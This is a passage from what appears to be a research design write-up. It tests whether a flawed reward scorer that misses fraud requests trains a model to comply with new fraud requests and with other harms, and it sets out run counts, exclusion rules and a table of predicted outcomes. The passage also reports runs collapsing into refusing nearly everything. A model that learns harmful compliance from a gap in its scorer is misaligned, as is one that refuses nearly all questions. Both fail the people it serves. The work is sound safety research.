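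The experimenter should also decide beforehand what to do with runs that collapse. Yue and Vance excluded 31 of their 814 runs from comparisons between scorers because the policy answered "I don't know" to at least 95% of new questions. In one control, which used random rejections, 17 of 91 runs collapsed into refusing nearly everything. Excluding such runs can therefore change a control's results more than those of the arm it is compared with. Reporting results with and without them shows whether the conclusion depends on the exclusion rule.

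Researchers who write down their main tests in advance are less tempted to report whichever comparison worked. Yue and Vance named ten main tests, corrected them for multiple testing, and published all 95 claims they had examined, ten of which failed. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training.

### A complete design

A full test needs eleven runs for each of the full, gap, scattered-error and strictness-matched arms. Three more runs with an inverted scorer are probably enough, because the expected effect is very large. That makes 47 runs per starting policy, or 94 for two starting policies, one already trained to refuse and one trained only to be helpful. The runs by Yue and Vance took about three hours each on one modest GPU, so 94 runs would take about 280 GPU-hours, or more if the answers were longer.

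In the table, "higher" means the 95% interval for the difference lies above zero, and "equal" means it lies entirely within 10 points of zero. With eleven runs, an arm can count as "equal" only if the standard deviation between runs is about 11 points or less. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and more runs are needed. The table applies to each starting policy separately.

| Arms compared | Test | No transfer | Transfer within the region | Spread beyond the region |
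|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted and full | Compliance with new fraud requests | Inverted higher, or the test is void | Inverted higher | Inverted higher |
| Gap and full | Compliance with new fraud requests | Equal | Gap higher | Gap higher |
| Gap and full | Compliance with neighbouring and distant harms | Equal | Equal | Gap higher |
| Gap and scattered-error | Compliance with new fraud requests | Gap not higher | Gap higher | Gap higher |
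| Gap and strictness-matched | Compliance with new fraud requests | Gap not higher | Gap higher | Gap higher |
| Gap and full | Refusal of harmless look-alikes | Equal, and close to the untrained policy | Reported beside compliance | Reported beside compliance |
| Each trained arm and the untrained policy | Ordinary tasks and harmless questions about fraud | No loss of ability | No loss of ability | No loss of ability |
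| Gap and full | Human labels on a blind sample | Same direction as both reference judges | Same direction as both reference judges | Same direction as both reference judges |
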